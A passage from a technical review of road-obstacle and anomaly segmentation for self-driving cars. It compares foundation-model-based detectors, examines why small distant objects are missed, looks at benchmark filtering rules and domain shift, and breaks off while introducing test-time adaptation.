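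However, the per-pixel baseline is suspiciously weak. Jung and colleagues got an AP of 18.8 on the same Lost and Found images using plain MaxLogit and an older encoder. Labeling whole regions therefore probably helps with small obstacles by less than the 50 points in this comparison.

The effects of the encoder's size and its pretraining are harder to separate, because neither set of tests varies the pretraining alone. Cheng and colleagues pretrained Swin-L on ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt-L is also large and does much worse than Swin-L on Lost and Found. The larger encoder is also slower. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on COCO, Mask2Former processed 8.6 images per second with ResNet-50 and 4.0 with Swin-L and twice as many queries. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.6 metres per image at the first rate and 3.5 metres at the second.

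A per-pixel network can also do well with a strong pretrained encoder. Shoeb and colleagues trained a per-pixel DINOv2 network to maximise entropy on COCO outliers. On Lost and Found, it has a higher AP than RbA, a far lower FPR95 (1.15% against 22.57%) and nearly the same component F1. On the obstacle track, where the roads are less familiar, it scores at least 11 points lower in AP and 18 points lower in component F1 than all four mask-based detectors trained with outliers.

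## Can large pretrained vision and language models find unknown objects?

DINOv2 learned from far more than street scenes, and so did several other general-purpose models that now appear in anomaly detectors:

- DINOv2, which supplies the patch features for PixOOD, learns from a large collection of unlabelled images.
- Segment Anything (SAM) outlines the region at a given point or inside a given box, without naming it. It learned from over a billion masks on 11 million images. Its successor, SAM 2, also follows objects through video.
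- CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It places both in one feature space, so it can measure how well an image matches any phrase.
- Open-vocabulary detectors draw boxes around objects that match a text description. The best known here is Grounding DINO, a different model from DINOv2 despite the name.

Anomaly detectors use these models to get better features, to propose regions, or to check a suspicious region against words.

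### Better features

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, wanted to train on outliers without disturbing DINOv2's features. They first trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes with DINOv2 as its frozen encoder. They then froze the rest of the network and added UEM, the unknown estimation module, which increases the number of parameters by less than 1%. UEM learns from pasted COCO objects to estimate how likely a pixel is under the outliers ($p_{\text{out}}$) and under the known classes as a whole ($p_{\text{in}}$). The anomaly score is

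$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{out}}(x)-\log p_{\text{in}}(x)-\max_k f(x)_k.$$

The last term is MaxLogit. Suppose the largest logit is 6 on a crate and 4 on a distant pole, so MaxLogit alone ranks the pole as more anomalous. If UEM gives the crate a 90% probability of being an outlier and a 10% probability of being known, and the pole the reverse, the scores become −3.8 for the crate and −6.2 for the pole, so the crate now ranks as more anomalous.

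Nayal and colleagues derive the formula from the logarithm of the softmax confidence, dropping its normalising term because it does not affect the maximum. But dropping the term changes how pixels rank, so in effect they replaced softmax confidence with MaxLogit.

They compared three encoders. The "known only" columns use the estimated density of the known classes, without outliers. All figures are percentages, and the Fishyscapes columns are for the Lost and Found validation images.

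| Encoder | Cityscapes mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP, known only | RoadAnomaly AP, full score | Fishyscapes AP, known only | Fishyscapes AP, full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 81.6 | 32.3 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 43.5 |
| CLIP | 77.8 | 50.7 | 87.8 | 13.3 | 55.8 |
| DINOv2 | 82.8 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 15.0 | 79.0 |

Swin-B and DINOv2 segment the known classes almost equally well, but DINOv2 is far better at finding unknown objects. CLIP also finds unknown objects better than Swin-B does, although it segments the known classes worse. Nayal and colleagues attribute these advantages to the larger and more varied pretraining data of CLIP and DINOv2. The encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

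The encoder explains nearly all of UEM's success on RoadAnomaly. When the team trained the older method PEBAL on DINOv2, its AP there rose from 45.1 to 93.0, level with UEM. But on the small obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, using DINOv2 lowered PEBAL's AP from 58.8 to 51.1 and RbA's from 70.8 to 49.8, so UEM's design matters for small obstacles.

The best version of UEM reaches an AP of 95.6 on RoadAnomaly21. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* also adds a small module to frozen DINOv2 features. This module classifies each feature vector separately, so that the road around a small object has less influence on the object's score.

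### Region proposals

Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, applied the likelihood ratio to whole regions. Their method, LR, has four steps:

1. SAM outlines the region at each point of a regular grid. The program discards poor masks, duplicates and masks outside the road area.
2. For each remaining region, LR takes a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside SAM.
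3. It compares the vector with 10,000 stored vectors from free road and 10,000 from obstacles, and averages the similarity to the five closest in each set.
4. It flags the region if the similarity to obstacles is at least as high as the similarity to free road.

A region with a similarity of 0.8 to obstacles and 0.7 to free road therefore counts as an obstacle. This rule needs no threshold tuned on anomalies. It treats obstacles and free road as equally common, which overestimates obstacles, but the team prefers this for safety.

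The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the theoretical reason for using a ratio. At a given false-alarm rate, no test misses fewer obstacles than the likelihood ratio test. However, the lemma assumes that both distributions are known exactly, while LR uses only similarities to stored examples.

Part of LR's lead may also come from those examples. The team took them from its internal recordings of labelled road obstacles, made with a test vehicle in cities and on motorways. Most competing methods learn from pasted COCO objects, which look less like the test data.

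On the cleaned Lost and Found images, LR has a component F1 of 72.6 and a component precision of 95.9, both the highest in the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues. Of the ways to estimate the ratio, normalizing flows separated the training examples best, but they lowered F1 on the obstacle track from 78.4 to 62.7.

The main weakness is that SAM does not outline some obstacles at all. Shoeb and colleagues confirm that this causes LR's poor FPR95 on Lost and Found. Small obstacles can lie between the grid points. Placing points only where a segmentation network is uncertain might help, but SAM would then miss every obstacle that the network confidently labels *road*.

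The LR paper lists a component F1 of 67.2 for UEM on the obstacle track, while the survey lists 43.3. Their pixel-level figures for UEM agree, so its 13th place by component F1 may result from how its scores were turned into masks.

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses Grounding DINO to draw boxes, rather than outlines, around likely anomalies. Grounding DINO receives three extra inputs from a segmentation network: its label map, its softmax entropy and the softmax distance that SynBoost also uses. An existing detector, RPL or RbA, scores the pixels, and a small network chooses one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside. A pixel inside a box can therefore be marked as anomalous with a score that would be too low on open road.

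| Detector | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 F1 | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 71.6 | 83.4 | 30.1 | 85.9 | 56.6 |
| RPL with OoDDINO | 87.1 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| RbA | 85.4 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 91.8 | 60.9 |
| RbA with OoDDINO | 95.2 | 85.6 | 54.9 | 94.5 | 89.9 |

OoDDINO improves every result except RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly21, which falls by more than five points even though that dataset resembles RoadAnomaly. On RoadAnomaly itself, OoDDINO with RbA reaches a very low FPR95 of 2.1%. OoDDINO's F1 of 89.9 on the obstacle track is surprisingly high. UNO outlines obstacles almost as well there, with a mean sIoU of 71.0 against 73.0, but its F1 is only 77.7. OoDDINO's better component precision may explain part of the difference.

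Grounding DINO needed the extra inputs to improve on RPL. When Liu and colleagues used its ordinary boxes and treated everything outside them as normal, RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 71.6 to 63.3. They attribute the drop to missed and misplaced boxes. Adding the uncertainty inputs raised AP to 85.1, and also adding the two thresholds raised it to 87.1.

### Checking a region against words

VL-Anomaly, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, uses CLIP to suppress false alarms in sky and vegetation. It starts from Mask2Anomaly and trains its features to match CLIP's text vector for the correct class, so that a pixel of a tree moves closer to the text for *vegetation*. The text is the class name plus 16 learned vectors that take the place of a hand-written phrase. The anomaly score is

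$$s=1-\max_k\left(0.7\,S^{k}_{\text{conf}}+0.2\,S^{k}_{\text{text}}+0.1\,S^{k}_{\text{img}}\right),$$

where $S^{k}_{\text{conf}}$ is the segmentation network's confidence in class $k$, $S^{k}_{\text{text}}$ the match between the pixel's features and the text, and $S^{k}_{\text{img}}$ the match between the whole image and the text.

On RoadAnomaly21, AP rose from 88.7 to 95.1 and FPR95 fell from 14.6% to 3.5%. On the obstacle track, AP fell from 93.3 to 91.0. Only the road is scored on that track, so removing false alarms from sky or vegetation does not improve the result. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand after looking at several datasets, which they list as a limitation.

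The largest gain that He and colleagues report is doubtful. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, they give an AP of 46.0 for Mask2Anomaly and 69.5 for VL-Anomaly. But Yan and Elger list 69.4 for Mask2Anomaly on the same images, which would reduce the gain to 0.1. Some baseline scores in He and colleagues' table, including an AP of 2.9 for softmax entropy, also match published results on the hidden test images. Comparisons within their own system are safer evidence. For example, replacing hand-written phrases with learned ones raised AP from 64.0 to 69.7.

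The road-aware filter that Yan and Elger published in July 2026 builds on Maskomaly and needs no further training. An obstacle often leaves a hole in Mask2Former's road mask, so the filter draws a filled outline around the road and cuts out the image patch at each gap inside it. CLIP compares the patch with 19 phrases, one for each Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one phrase scores above 80%, the patch counts as a known object. Otherwise its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

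CLIP's percentages come from a softmax over the phrases, so here too a crate's probability must be assigned to the 19 known classes. Adding general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" lets CLIP assign that probability elsewhere. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, Maskomaly's AP rose from 17.2 to 67.4 with the filter and to 75.0 with the general phrases. On RoadAnomaly, where the objects are larger and often off the road, the full method raised AP only from 73.2 to 75.6.

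Yan and Elger call 75.0 the best AP of any method on those Fishyscapes images, but their table omits UEM, EAM and UNO, which all do better after training on outliers. Their AP is still well above the 61.0 that RbA reaches without outlier training. They do not test the road gaps without CLIP, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from language.

### Without any training for the task

*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* gives a low estimate of how well pretrained models can find unknown objects without anomaly training. Its clustering method, which uses the large convolutional network InternImage, has an AP of 50.02 on RoadAnomaly, compared with 95.21 for OoDDINO. With the smaller version of InternImage, the AP is 37.3.

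This gap overstates the value of training, because the clustering method is deliberately simple. The nearest-neighbour method of Galesso and colleagues also needs no anomaly training, and it reaches 85.6. "Training-free" is used loosely here, because both methods use segmentation networks that had already learned the Cityscapes classes. The InternImage paper marks PEBAL as training-free, although its text describes PEBAL as trained on outliers.

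In September 2026, Varghese and colleagues used two pretrained models without adapting either to driving. They prompted SAM 2 to segment the road and treated low confidence that a pixel is road as a sign of an obstacle. If $\ell_i$ is SAM 2's logit for road at pixel $i$, the anomaly score is $1-\sigma(\ell_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts a logit to a value between 0 and 1.

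The result depends heavily on the prompt given to SAM 2. With a single point at the bottom of the image, AP was 7.1 on the SOS videos and 4.5 on Lost and Found. Using three points on the road and two points above it marked as "not road" raised AP to 18.9 and 24.5. Adding a box around the lower 70% of the image raised it further, to 93.3 and 71.1. The placement of the points relies on a forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the car could lie under one of them.

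A second model, Depth Anything V2, estimates depth from the single image and helps to remove flat false alarms such as manhole covers. For each flagged patch $C$, the method compares the median depth inside it with the median depth in a ring of road $R$ around it:

$$\Delta=\left|\,\text{median}_{i\in C}\,d_i-\text{median}_{i\in R}\,d_i\,\right|.$$

Depths range from 0 to 1 in each image, and the method discards a patch if $\Delta$ is below 0.001. This filter raised component F1 from 23.0 to 33.7 on SOS, but only from 48.9 to 49.6 on Lost and Found. It can also discard real hazards that lie flat on the road, such as a spill.

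On the hidden obstacle images, the method by Varghese and colleagues has an AP of 51.3 and a component F1 of 43.2, compared with 15.7 and 6.3 for softmax confidence. On RoadAnomaly21, the method's AP is 14.6, which is no better than guessing. They designed it only for obstacles on the road, and it also gives high scores to houses and sky because they are not road.

### Naming the unknown object

An anomaly map does not distinguish a deer from a mattress, although a driver would react differently to each. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, introduced Clipomaly in December 2025 to find the object and name it:

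1. A version of CLIP adapted to Cityscapes compares each part of the image with the 19 class names. Where the softmax entropy over the names is high, no name fits clearly. A standard algorithm called graph cut turns this map into a connected unknown region.
2. An image-tagging model called RAM suggests words for the whole picture. A lighter version takes the best-matching words from a dictionary instead.
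3. Clipomaly picks the word that best fits the unknown region, for example *donkey*.
4. An open-vocabulary segmentation network labels the image again with the 19 class names and the new word. Every pixel that it labels *donkey* counts as anomalous.

The last step removes the cause of the problem, because the network now has a label for the donkey. It also makes a separate threshold unnecessary.

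With RAM, Clipomaly has an AP of 84.7 on RoadAnomaly, slightly above the 82.4 of UNO without proxy outliers. Its FPR95 is worse, at 14.9% against 9.2%. The version that uses the WordNet dictionary has an AP of 76.5. Reichard and colleagues compared the names from each version with their own labels, using a language model to measure similarity in meaning. RAM's names scored 0.69 and WordNet's scored 0.44. Some of the dictionary's errors are harmless, such as "Indian elephant" for an elephant. A variant that can add several words sometimes names objects that aren't there, including a fox and a puddle.

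Graph cut starts from the most uncertain tenth of every image, so Clipomaly searches for an unknown region even in an ordinary street. The final segmentation may correct this by assigning no pixels to the new word, but how often it does so cannot be measured on test sets where every image contains an anomaly. Clipomaly also segments the known classes less accurately, with an mIoU of 69.6% on Cityscapes against about 83% for the DINOv2 networks. Naming unknown objects accounts for only about 0.2 points of this gap, because the mIoU is 69.8% with only the 19 class names.

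### Is a cow unknown to a model that has seen the web?

CLIP's 400 million training images almost certainly include cows and crates, and the training data for DINOv2 and SAM probably does too. For these models, a cow on the road is unknown only because the 19 Cityscapes classes don't include it. The benchmarks remain valid, since OOD means belonging to no known class, but they test whether a model detects objects outside a list of labels, not how it handles objects missing from its pretraining data.

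Most earlier encoders had this problem too, because they were trained on ImageNet, which also contains many animals. Web images make the overlap with supposedly unknown objects much larger and harder to check.

Reichard and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training covered many concepts, but they class Clipomaly among methods without outlier data because it was not trained on images labeled as anomalies. This rule is workable for a leaderboard, but it groups Clipomaly, whose tagger has a vocabulary covering most everyday objects, with Maskomaly, which has no such vocabulary.

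A car must avoid hitting a cow whether or not its encoder has seen one before, and earlier exposure to cows helps. But if the test objects are common on the web, the test score may overstate how well a detector finds debris that is rare there, such as a twisted trailer part.

The encoder comparison by Nayal and colleagues is mildly reassuring on this point. Replacing Swin-B with DINOv2 raised AP by 27 points on RoadAnomaly, half of which shows animals, and by 35 points on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which shows lost cargo and other small obstacles. The benefit is therefore not limited to animals, though pictures of boxes and pallets are also common online. A stricter test would need kinds of objects that did not exist when the pretraining data was collected, since new photographs of familiar objects would still show things the model may have seen in pretraining.

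### Where the leaderboards stand

RbA still has the highest published AP on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, at 95.12, according to the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues. UEM and the RbA version of OoDDINO are within a point of it, and OoDDINO has the highest component F1, ahead of LR.

In December 2025, Reichard and colleagues reproduced part of the public RoadAnomaly21 ranking, covering only methods they class as using no outlier data. Newer entries may have changed the order since.

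| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.10 | 2.27 |
| SOTA-UEM | 95.77 | 2.49 |
| FlowCLAS | 94.33 | 6.58 |
| SOTA-RbA | 93.89 | 7.86 |
| Maskomaly | 93.55 | 6.87 |
| Clipomaly | 92.23 | 8.78 |
| ContMAV | 90.20 | 3.83 |

"SOTA" is the name of a method here, not a claim to be state of the art. Its combination with UEM fits oddly in this list because UEM trains on pasted COCO objects. UNO does barely better with proxy outliers, so they no longer make much difference at the top of this track. The leading methods' scores are also so close that results on a few of the 100 images could change their ranking. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues already considered the existing benchmarks saturated.

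The current rankings on Fishyscapes are less clear, because the 2026 papers by Yan and Elger and by He and colleagues report their own methods' results on its public validation images, not on the hidden test images that determine the leaderboard.

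## Why are small and rare objects still missed?

An object looks smaller the farther it is from the camera. If the camera has a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels high. The Cityscapes camera has a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, so a box 30 cm on each side appears about 6.8 pixels high at 100 metres. Its front covers about 46 of the two million pixels in the frame.

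Whether a car needs to see that far depends on its speed. The table assumes that the car takes one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the box at that distance | Pixels it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 24.5 pixels | 600 |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 8.2 pixels | 67 |
| 130 km/h | 129 m | 5.2 pixels | 28 |

At the last point where the car can stop in time, the box still looks fairly large in town but covers a few dozen pixels on a motorway. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 138 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and at that distance the box covers about 24 pixels.

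Many networks also work on a coarser grid than the image's pixels. At 100 metres, the box fills less than a quarter of one of DINOv2's 14 × 14-pixel patches, so the patch's feature vector mostly describes road. The box doesn't become as tall as a patch until it is 48 metres away. Laser scanners have a similar problem. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which introduces a LiDAR dataset for road anomalies, notes that a small distant object may have only a few points.

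Benchmarks mostly test objects that appear larger than a 30 cm box does at motorway distances. The average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers about 2,000 pixels, as the box would at 15 metres with the Cityscapes camera. A few very large obstacles raise that average, but a high pixel-level score is still weak evidence that a model can detect the box at motorway distances.

### How large objects dominate training

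Training can make the problem worse. Outlier exposure usually averages its loss over all outlier pixels. If object $k$ has $N_k$ pixels and an average loss of $\bar\ell_k$ per pixel, the outlier part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{\sum_k N_k\,\bar\ell_k}{\sum_k N_k}.$$

Each object's influence is proportional to its area. The simplest alternative averages within each of the $K$ objects first:

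$$L_{\text{object}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar\ell_k.$$

The earlier example had one object of 20,000 pixels and ten of 100 pixels each. Suppose the network has learned to flag the large object, with a loss of 0.1 per pixel, but misses the small ones, with a loss of 3 per pixel. The pixel average is only 0.24, while the object average is 2.74. Learning all ten small objects perfectly would lower the pixel average by just 0.14, so training on that average does little to push the network to learn them.

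Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving No OOD Instance Behind*, use a theoretical analysis to argue that such global objectives cause the poor results of outlier training on small anomalies. Their method, LNOIB, adds one objective at the level of individual objects and another for the network's internal features. The features of a small object tend to blend into those of the road around it, so the second objective trains the network to keep them apart.

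LNOIB changes only training, so it can be combined with existing outlier methods and does not slow the detector. It improved several such methods, most clearly on component measures. This fits the explanation, because those measures weight small and large objects equally. However, component F1 also rises when a detector produces fewer false patches, so a higher F1 alone does not show that the detector finds more small objects.

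Equal weighting has a drawback too. In the example, a pixel of a small object counts 200 times as much as a pixel of the large one, so a labelling error in a small object also counts 200 times as much. Such errors are most likely at the edges, which contain 36 of the 100 pixels in a 10 × 10 object.

The size of the training outliers may also matter. In their 2021 study, the smallest patches that Bevandić and colleagues pasted into street images covered 0.1% of the image. In a full Cityscapes frame, that would be about 2,100 pixels, or 45 times the area of the box at 100 metres.

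### Results by object size

Chan and colleagues sorted the 388 obstacles of RoadObstacle21 into eight groups by size, with 66 in the group of smallest obstacles and 46 in each of the others. They did the same for the anomalies of RoadAnomaly21. In both datasets, detectors outlined larger objects better, as measured by mean sIoU.

The detectors missed many objects completely, without flagging a single pixel, and these misses were concentrated among the smallest objects. Poor outlines therefore explain only part of the low component scores.

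Results were worse still on Lidar SOD, where the average obstacle covers 0.03% of the image, or about 280 pixels. SynBoost had the highest AP of the methods tested, at 12.5, but missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles at the most lenient overlap threshold. (This count is from the paper's table; its text gives 1,100.) Maximised entropy, the best method on RoadObstacle21 at the time, missed 1,159. Size is only one cause. Many of the images are also dark or blurred, and some obstacles are barely visible to a person.

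### The rule that deletes small patches

By default, the benchmark deletes predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 pixels on the anomaly track before computing component measures. Chan and colleagues introduced this filter to reduce false components, and they say they based the limits on the smallest labelled objects.

But the smallest obstacle has 18 pixels and the smallest anomaly has 122, so some real objects are smaller than both limits allow. A detector that outlined the 18-pixel obstacle perfectly would get no credit. With the Cityscapes camera, the 30 cm box drops below 50 pixels beyond 96 metres and below 500 pixels beyond 30 metres.

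Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter may hide a method's ability to find small objects, which is one of the main advantages of segmentation and matters for safety when the object is lost cargo or debris. They also object that the filter keeps methods from being penalized for small false alarms scattered across the road.

Comparing results with and without the filter helps to judge both objections. The table counts missed objects and false components at an overlap threshold of 50%, and gives the mean component F1 over all thresholds. The obstacle track has 388 objects and the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set has 165.

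| Method and test | Missed, with filter | Missed, without | False components, with filter | False components, without | Mean F1, with filter | Mean F1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy, obstacle track | 177 | 177 | 158 | 758 | 54.2 | 30.3 |
| SynBoost, obstacle track | 185 | 185 | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Road inpainting, obstacle track | 131 | 127 | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2 | 9.3 |
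| Maximised entropy, Fishyscapes | 121 | 113 | 56 | 1,160 | 30.0 | 6.9 |
| SynBoost, Fishyscapes | 107 | 97 | 62 | 723 | 38.0 | 13.3 |

On the obstacle track, the filter hid very few correct detections: none of the eleven methods tested there found more than four additional obstacles without it. The first objection is stronger for the Fishyscapes images, where SynBoost found 68 objects without the filter and 58 with it. Chan and colleagues evaluated those images as part of the anomaly track, so the 500-pixel limit presumably applied.

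The second objection is much stronger. Without the filter, maximised entropy produces almost five times as many false components on the obstacle track, and its F1 score falls by 24 points. A car could not ignore these false components, because some real obstacles are just as small.

These figures come from detectors published by 2021. A newer detector that finds more tiny obstacles would lose more to the filter, unless its team submitted its own masks. The corresponding results for RoadAnomaly21 are unreliable. Some methods have slightly more false components with the filter than without it, and deleting patches cannot cause that increase.

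The filter may also have affected the breakdown by size. If Chan and colleagues left it on, it may have deleted detections of some obstacles they counted as completely overlooked.

### More pixels and closer crops

The most direct remedy is a camera with higher resolution. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction makes the box 13.6 pixels high at 100 metres, almost the size of a DINOv2 patch. But the image then has four times as many pixels, and a transformer that compares every patch with every other makes 16 times as many comparisons.

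Enlarging an existing image or its feature map gives the network a finer grid but no new detail. It is also slow. In PixOOD, it nearly quadrupled processing time and raised average AP by 2.7 points, although AP may understate the benefit for small objects.

It takes less computation to process the full frame once and then run the detector again on a crop of the distant road, enlarged to the size of the full frame. If the crop is half as wide and half as high as the frame, the box is 13.6 pixels in the enlarged image, and the second pass takes about as much computation as the first. However, the crop has to follow the road around bends and over hills, and it doesn't help detect obstacles outside it.

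### Using several video frames

An approaching obstacle appears in many video frames, so a detector could combine weak evidence from several of them. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* tested this idea with CC-SAM2, a detector that keeps SAM 2 frozen and adds a decoder to predict a mask for each known class. CC-SAM2 scores pixels as MaxLogit does, and its main version processes two frames together.

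The study also introduced Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle (AsRO), a dataset with much longer videos. It has 12,480 frames from China, with obstacles such as traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins. The table compares CC-SAM2 with two detectors that process each frame separately.

| Test | Method | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | MaxLogit | 10.4 | 36.1 | 46.1 | 44.3 |
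| Lost and Found | EAM | 7.3 | 93.3 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Lost and Found | CC-SAM2 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| SOS | MaxLogit | 74.4 | 21.0 | 53.4 | 31.4 |
| SOS | EAM | 71.8 | 64.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| SOS | CC-SAM2 | 79.2 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Lidar SOD | MaxLogit | 1.8 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 14.6 |
| Lidar SOD | EAM | 5.1 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Lidar SOD | CC-SAM2 | 14.0 | 25.6 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| AsRO | EAM | 0.7 | 99.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
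| AsRO | CC-SAM2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 16.8 | 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, so it gives fewer obstacle pixels a very low score. But it outlines individual obstacles worse than MaxLogit on all three datasets where both were tested. On AsRO, a component F1 of 0.5 out of 100 means that both methods fail almost completely.

The study credits the low FPR95 to the use of several frames, but CC-SAM2 also uses a different pretrained network from the single-frame methods. A fair test would run CC-SAM2 on one frame at a time. The study instead compared two, four and eight frames on SOS. AP fell from 65.3 with two frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. FPR95 improved slightly with four frames, from 3.5% to 2.7%, then rose to 6.1% with eight.

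The long gap between frames may explain the decline. The labelled frames in SOS are about a third of a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres in that time. The team expects more frames to help if they are closer together. The two-frame version also has an AP of 65.3 in this test but 79.2 in the main comparison on the same dataset, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

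The study provides even less information about very small obstacles, because the team removed those under 100 pixels from Lidar SOD and under 225 pixels from SOS and Lost and Found. With the Cityscapes camera, the 225-pixel limit would exclude the 30 cm box beyond 45 metres. The SOS videos begin only 20 metres from the obstacle anyway.

### Rare known classes

Rarity can cause errors even when an object is large. A detector may flag a tram that fills half the image as unknown if the training images contain few trams. Shoeb and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of density scores, which cannot distinguish a rare example of a known class from an unknown object.

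A density model learns how common each kind of pixel is in the training data as a whole:

$$p(x)=\sum_k P(k)\,p(x\mid k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of training pixels in class $k$. Suppose road makes up 40% of these pixels and trains make up 0.2%, and a typical pixel of each is equally likely within its own class. If the classes hardly overlap, the road pixel has 200 times the density of the train pixel. An unknown object that looks somewhat like road could have a hundredth of the road's density and still appear more normal than a real train.

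A classifier trained on the same data also learns to give common classes higher logits. In this example, the ideal difference between the road and train logits would include an extra log 200, or about 5.3, in favour of road. This is one possible reason for the low logits on real trains, which Jung and colleagues corrected by standardizing the logits for each class.

A likelihood ratio is another correction. A train may be unlikely under the known classes, but if it is even less likely under the outliers, it is still classified as known. This works only if the training outliers do not look much like trains.

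Large unknown objects can also be missed when they resemble a known class. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, detectors often labelled large anomalies as pedestrians or vehicles. One labelled a chair on the road as *other-vehicle* with high certainty, as measured by MaxLogit.

### A few dozen kinds of object

Many kinds of unusual objects appear on real roads, each very rarely. RoadAnomaly21 has 26 kinds, but 59 of its 100 images show only animals as anomalies. Another 23 show only vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, and 11 show only other things, such as cones and tents. The remaining 7 show both animals and vehicles.

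Chan and colleagues report separate results for the first three groups:

| Anomalies in the image | Maximised entropy AP | Maximised entropy FPR95 | Image resynthesis AP | Image resynthesis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92.2 | 7.2 | 51.4 | 26.5 |
| Vehicles | 79.0 | 17.8 | 57.8 | 25.6 |
| Other | 51.6 | 18.3 | 40.4 | 55.1 |

Maximised entropy does best on animals, perhaps because its COCO outliers include many of them, so its overall AP of 85.5 depends heavily on which objects people happened to photograph on roads. The "other" group is closest to lost cargo, but its 11 images are too few for a reliable estimate. AP also varies with the share of anomalous pixels in each group.

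Even a perfect result would leave much uncertainty about other kinds of object. Suppose a detector finds all of $n$ kinds, drawn at random from everything that can appear on a road. At 95% confidence, the share of all kinds that it would miss could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For the 31 kinds of object in RoadObstacle21, the estimated uncertainty is about 9%, and adding more photographs of the same kinds would not lower it. The true uncertainty is greater because Chan and colleagues chose from objects that they had available and could safely place on a road.

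## Do the results hold in new places, in bad weather and with other sensors?

The Cityscapes team avoided heavy rain and snow, so a snow-covered road is as unfamiliar to a detector trained on those images as a lost crate is. Snow is a domain shift rather than an anomaly like the crate, but each pixel gets only one anomaly score, and either can raise it.

Suppose the largest logit is 10 on dry asphalt, 5 on snow-covered asphalt and 4 on a crate. A MaxLogit threshold of −7 works well on dry roads, but in snow it flags the road along with the crate. A threshold of −4.5 would flag only the crate, but the car would need a way to detect when to switch. Wet asphalt can be worse. If a puddle reflecting the sky has a largest logit of 3, it scores as more anomalous than the crate, so every threshold that flags the crate also flags the puddle.

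Nightfall can change the brightness and contrast of the whole image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it as an example of covariate shift.

### Why PEBAL fails on new roads

PEBAL, which trains on pasted COCO objects, has an AP of 92.1 on the public images of Fishyscapes Static but only 4.98 on the obstacle track. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) attributes the gap to domain shift. The street scenes in Static come from Cityscapes itself, while the obstacle track has unfamiliar road surfaces and lighting.

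To test the effect of domain shift alone, they kept the same objects in the Static images and added artificial fog, colour changes and blur, each with a probability of 50%.

| Method | AP, original | AP, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 19.1 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 26.8 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| MaxLogit | 38.6 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 89.9 |
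| Energy | 41.7 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 89.9 |
| Maximised entropy | 72.9 | 52.3 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| PEBAL | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |

All six methods became almost useless at 95% recall. PEBAL kept the highest AP, but its AUROC fell from 99.6 to 67.6, the lowest of the six. Fog caused most of the decline. With fog alone, PEBAL's AP was 1.6 and its AUROC was 48.4, which is no better than guessing. Its AP was still 81.9 with colour changes alone and 89.5 with blur alone.

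On the obstacle track, unfamiliar road surfaces are a more likely cause than fog. Fog is probably not the direct cause because Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their main experiments, though Shoeb and colleagues describe the remaining 327 images as including night and snow. PEBAL's scores fit the road-surface explanation. Its FPR95 of 12.7% is better than the 16.6% of softmax confidence, but its AP is much lower (5.0 against 15.7). PEBAL therefore ranks most obstacle pixels above most of the road, but gives many of its highest scores to normal road.

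Small objects alone can't explain the fall, because PEBAL has an AP of 58.8 on the small obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Outlier training in general can't explain it either, since maximised entropy reaches 85.1 on the obstacle track.

### Adjusting the network to each image

ATTA, short for anomaly-aware test-time adaptation, adjusts a trained network separately for each new image, without using any labels. It has two stages.

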